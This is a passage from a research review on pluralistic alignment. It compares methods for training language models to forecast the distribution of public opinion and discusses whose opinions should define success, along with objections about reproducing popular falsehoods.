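Correct predictions also don't prove that a model has adopted the requested values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined whether models followed the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models had similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended policy. An organisation that checked only the final decisions would have missed this difference, and the models could decide new cases differently.

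### Training on a population's answers

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) tested whether a small chat model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, could learn the spread of American opinion. Jo trained the model on 70% of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, using log loss against the share of survey respondents who chose each answer, and held out 15% for testing.

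| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Original chat model, all questions | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned model, training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, unseen questions | 0.13 |

The model's results were similar on training questions and unseen ones, which suggests that it learned more than a list of answers. Choosing the best temperature for each question gave a slightly lower distance, but that method requires knowing the survey results in advance.

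Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. Training on almost any topic brought the model closer to people's answers on the rest, but the size of the gain depended on how the topics were related. Training on questions about politics or COVID helped most with questions about trust in institutions. Training on attitudes to technology companies and AI helped with questions about online dating and social media.

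Open-ended answers were harder. In the game show *Family Feud*, contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." Jo trained the model on 10% of 8,714 such questions and generated 100 answers to each test question. The average distribution error on unseen questions fell by 0.07 to 0.67. The share of questions where none of the model's answers matched a human answer fell from about 30% to 20%.

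The side effects differed between the two datasets. Training on OpinionQA made the model less accurate on most topics in a general knowledge test, while training on *Family Feud* made it more accurate. But after the *Family Feud* training, the model stopped partway through about one in three short stories and often told the set-up of a joke without the punchline.

Jo describes this as a loss of creative ability, but the model may simply have learned to stop after a few words because the training answers were so short. Training another copy on only the most popular answer to each question would show whether matching the whole distribution made any difference.

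Spectrum Tuning covers a much wider range of tasks. Sorensen and colleagues assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including opinion surveys, individual preferences and random draws from known distributions. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several examples in random order. The model learns to predict each example's output from the description and the examples before it. Training uses log loss on individual answers, which again rewards forecasting the true distribution.

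The tests covered three models and seven datasets from sources not used in training. Compared with the pretrained models, Spectrum Tuning moved forecasts closer to the target distributions in 10 of 21 comparisons, made no significant difference in 10 and moved them further away in 1. For Gemma 3 12B on GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions, was 0.270 for the chat version, 0.094 for the pretrained version and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning.

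So about nine tenths of the difference between the chat and tuned versions already existed before Spectrum Tuning began. Jo started from a chat model and didn't test the pretrained one, so some of the improvement in that study may also have come from undoing the effects of chat training.

Spectrum Tuning did more to widen the range of usable answers. The pretrained models put only about half their probability on valid options, and tuning raised that to more than 90%. But the tuned models are generally worse than chat models on standard tests of ability, and they often fail to follow precise instructions, such as a request for five words. They may suit opinion forecasting better than everyday use as assistants.

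Modular Pluralism, a 2024 method by Feng and colleagues, combines models trained on data from different communities. For an Overton reply, another model summarises the community models' responses. For a distributional forecast, the system averages the community models' forecasts, weighted by each community's share of the population.

Correct weights can't compensate for stereotyped models. Suppose 60% of people belong to a community in which 90% favour strict carbon rules, and the rest belong to one in which 40% do. Overall support is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%. If each community model always gives its community's majority view, the weighted forecast is only 60%.

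Jo criticises Modular Pluralism for assuming that each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the system can't represent a community it leaves out, and that with equal weights, splitting one community into two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. In tests by Fu and colleagues, Modular Pluralism matched GPT-5.4 on the main test with 39.2, but scored lower on the adjusted OvertonBench (0.389 compared with 0.441).

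### Representative of whom?

A perfect match with public opinion means little until researchers say whose opinion they mean. The 60% to 40% vote on the flying question, for example, came from ten online workers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore classify studies by their aim and by the people whose answers define success, a group they call the human reference. The human reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by traits such as age or religion.

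They reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found that 29 specified both an aim and a suitable human reference. Some of the 29 evaluated more than one combination of aim and reference, so the counts in the table add up to 38.

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

A zero means that the review found no eligible work on that combination, though some may exist. Still, none of the four Overton studies tested whether a reply covered the views within a particular country or subgroup.

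A model can predict opinion well for one reference population and badly for another. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other favour a policy. A model that reverses these figures still correctly forecasts 50% support overall, but its forecast for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

Smaller groups reveal such errors but provide less evidence. OvertonBench had about 60 respondents per question. Dividing them into equal groups by two sexes and three political affiliations would leave about ten people in each, too few to identify the range of views within a group. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting group sizes and uncertainty, and collecting views separately from several well-sampled groups.

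### Objections and replies

Popular answers can be wrong, so a model that reproduces public opinion will also reproduce public error. Wu and Bodhwani reply that describing what people believe is a separate task from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. This reply works well for a model that forecasts a survey, but less well for a chatbot that presents the same distribution as its own answers, because users will reasonably take them as advice.

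In their 2024 roadmap for pluralistic alignment, Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call it reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it.

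The second criterion for a reasonable answer, popularity, lets in widely believed falsehoods. If a fifth of a population believed that COVID vaccines cause infertility, that claim could qualify. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to add restrictions, for example for safety, and warn that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance. They also suggest that models state how certain each answer is, which would help if certainty meant the strength of the evidence. Stating only the level of public support would make the false claim look more respectable.

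A developer therefore has to decide whether a question is contested before applying any of the three aims. A question counts as contested here only if informed, attentive people still disagree about it. A survey of the general public can't establish this on its own, since many respondents may know little about the subject.

Critics can also object that someone must choose the population, the reasonable views and the perspectives that users may request. Sorensen and colleagues accept this and say they don't try to settle whom models should represent. They reply that ordinary alignment involves the same choices without making them clear. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about data work. Annotators supply the labels, but managers or clients often decide which values those labels should prioritise.

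That reply is a better argument for disclosure than for any particular choice. A company could openly choose the American public as its reference and still serve users elsewhere poorly. It could weight every view equally, giving a view held by three people as much influence as one held by 49, or weight views by popularity and lose almost nothing by leaving out the view held by three.
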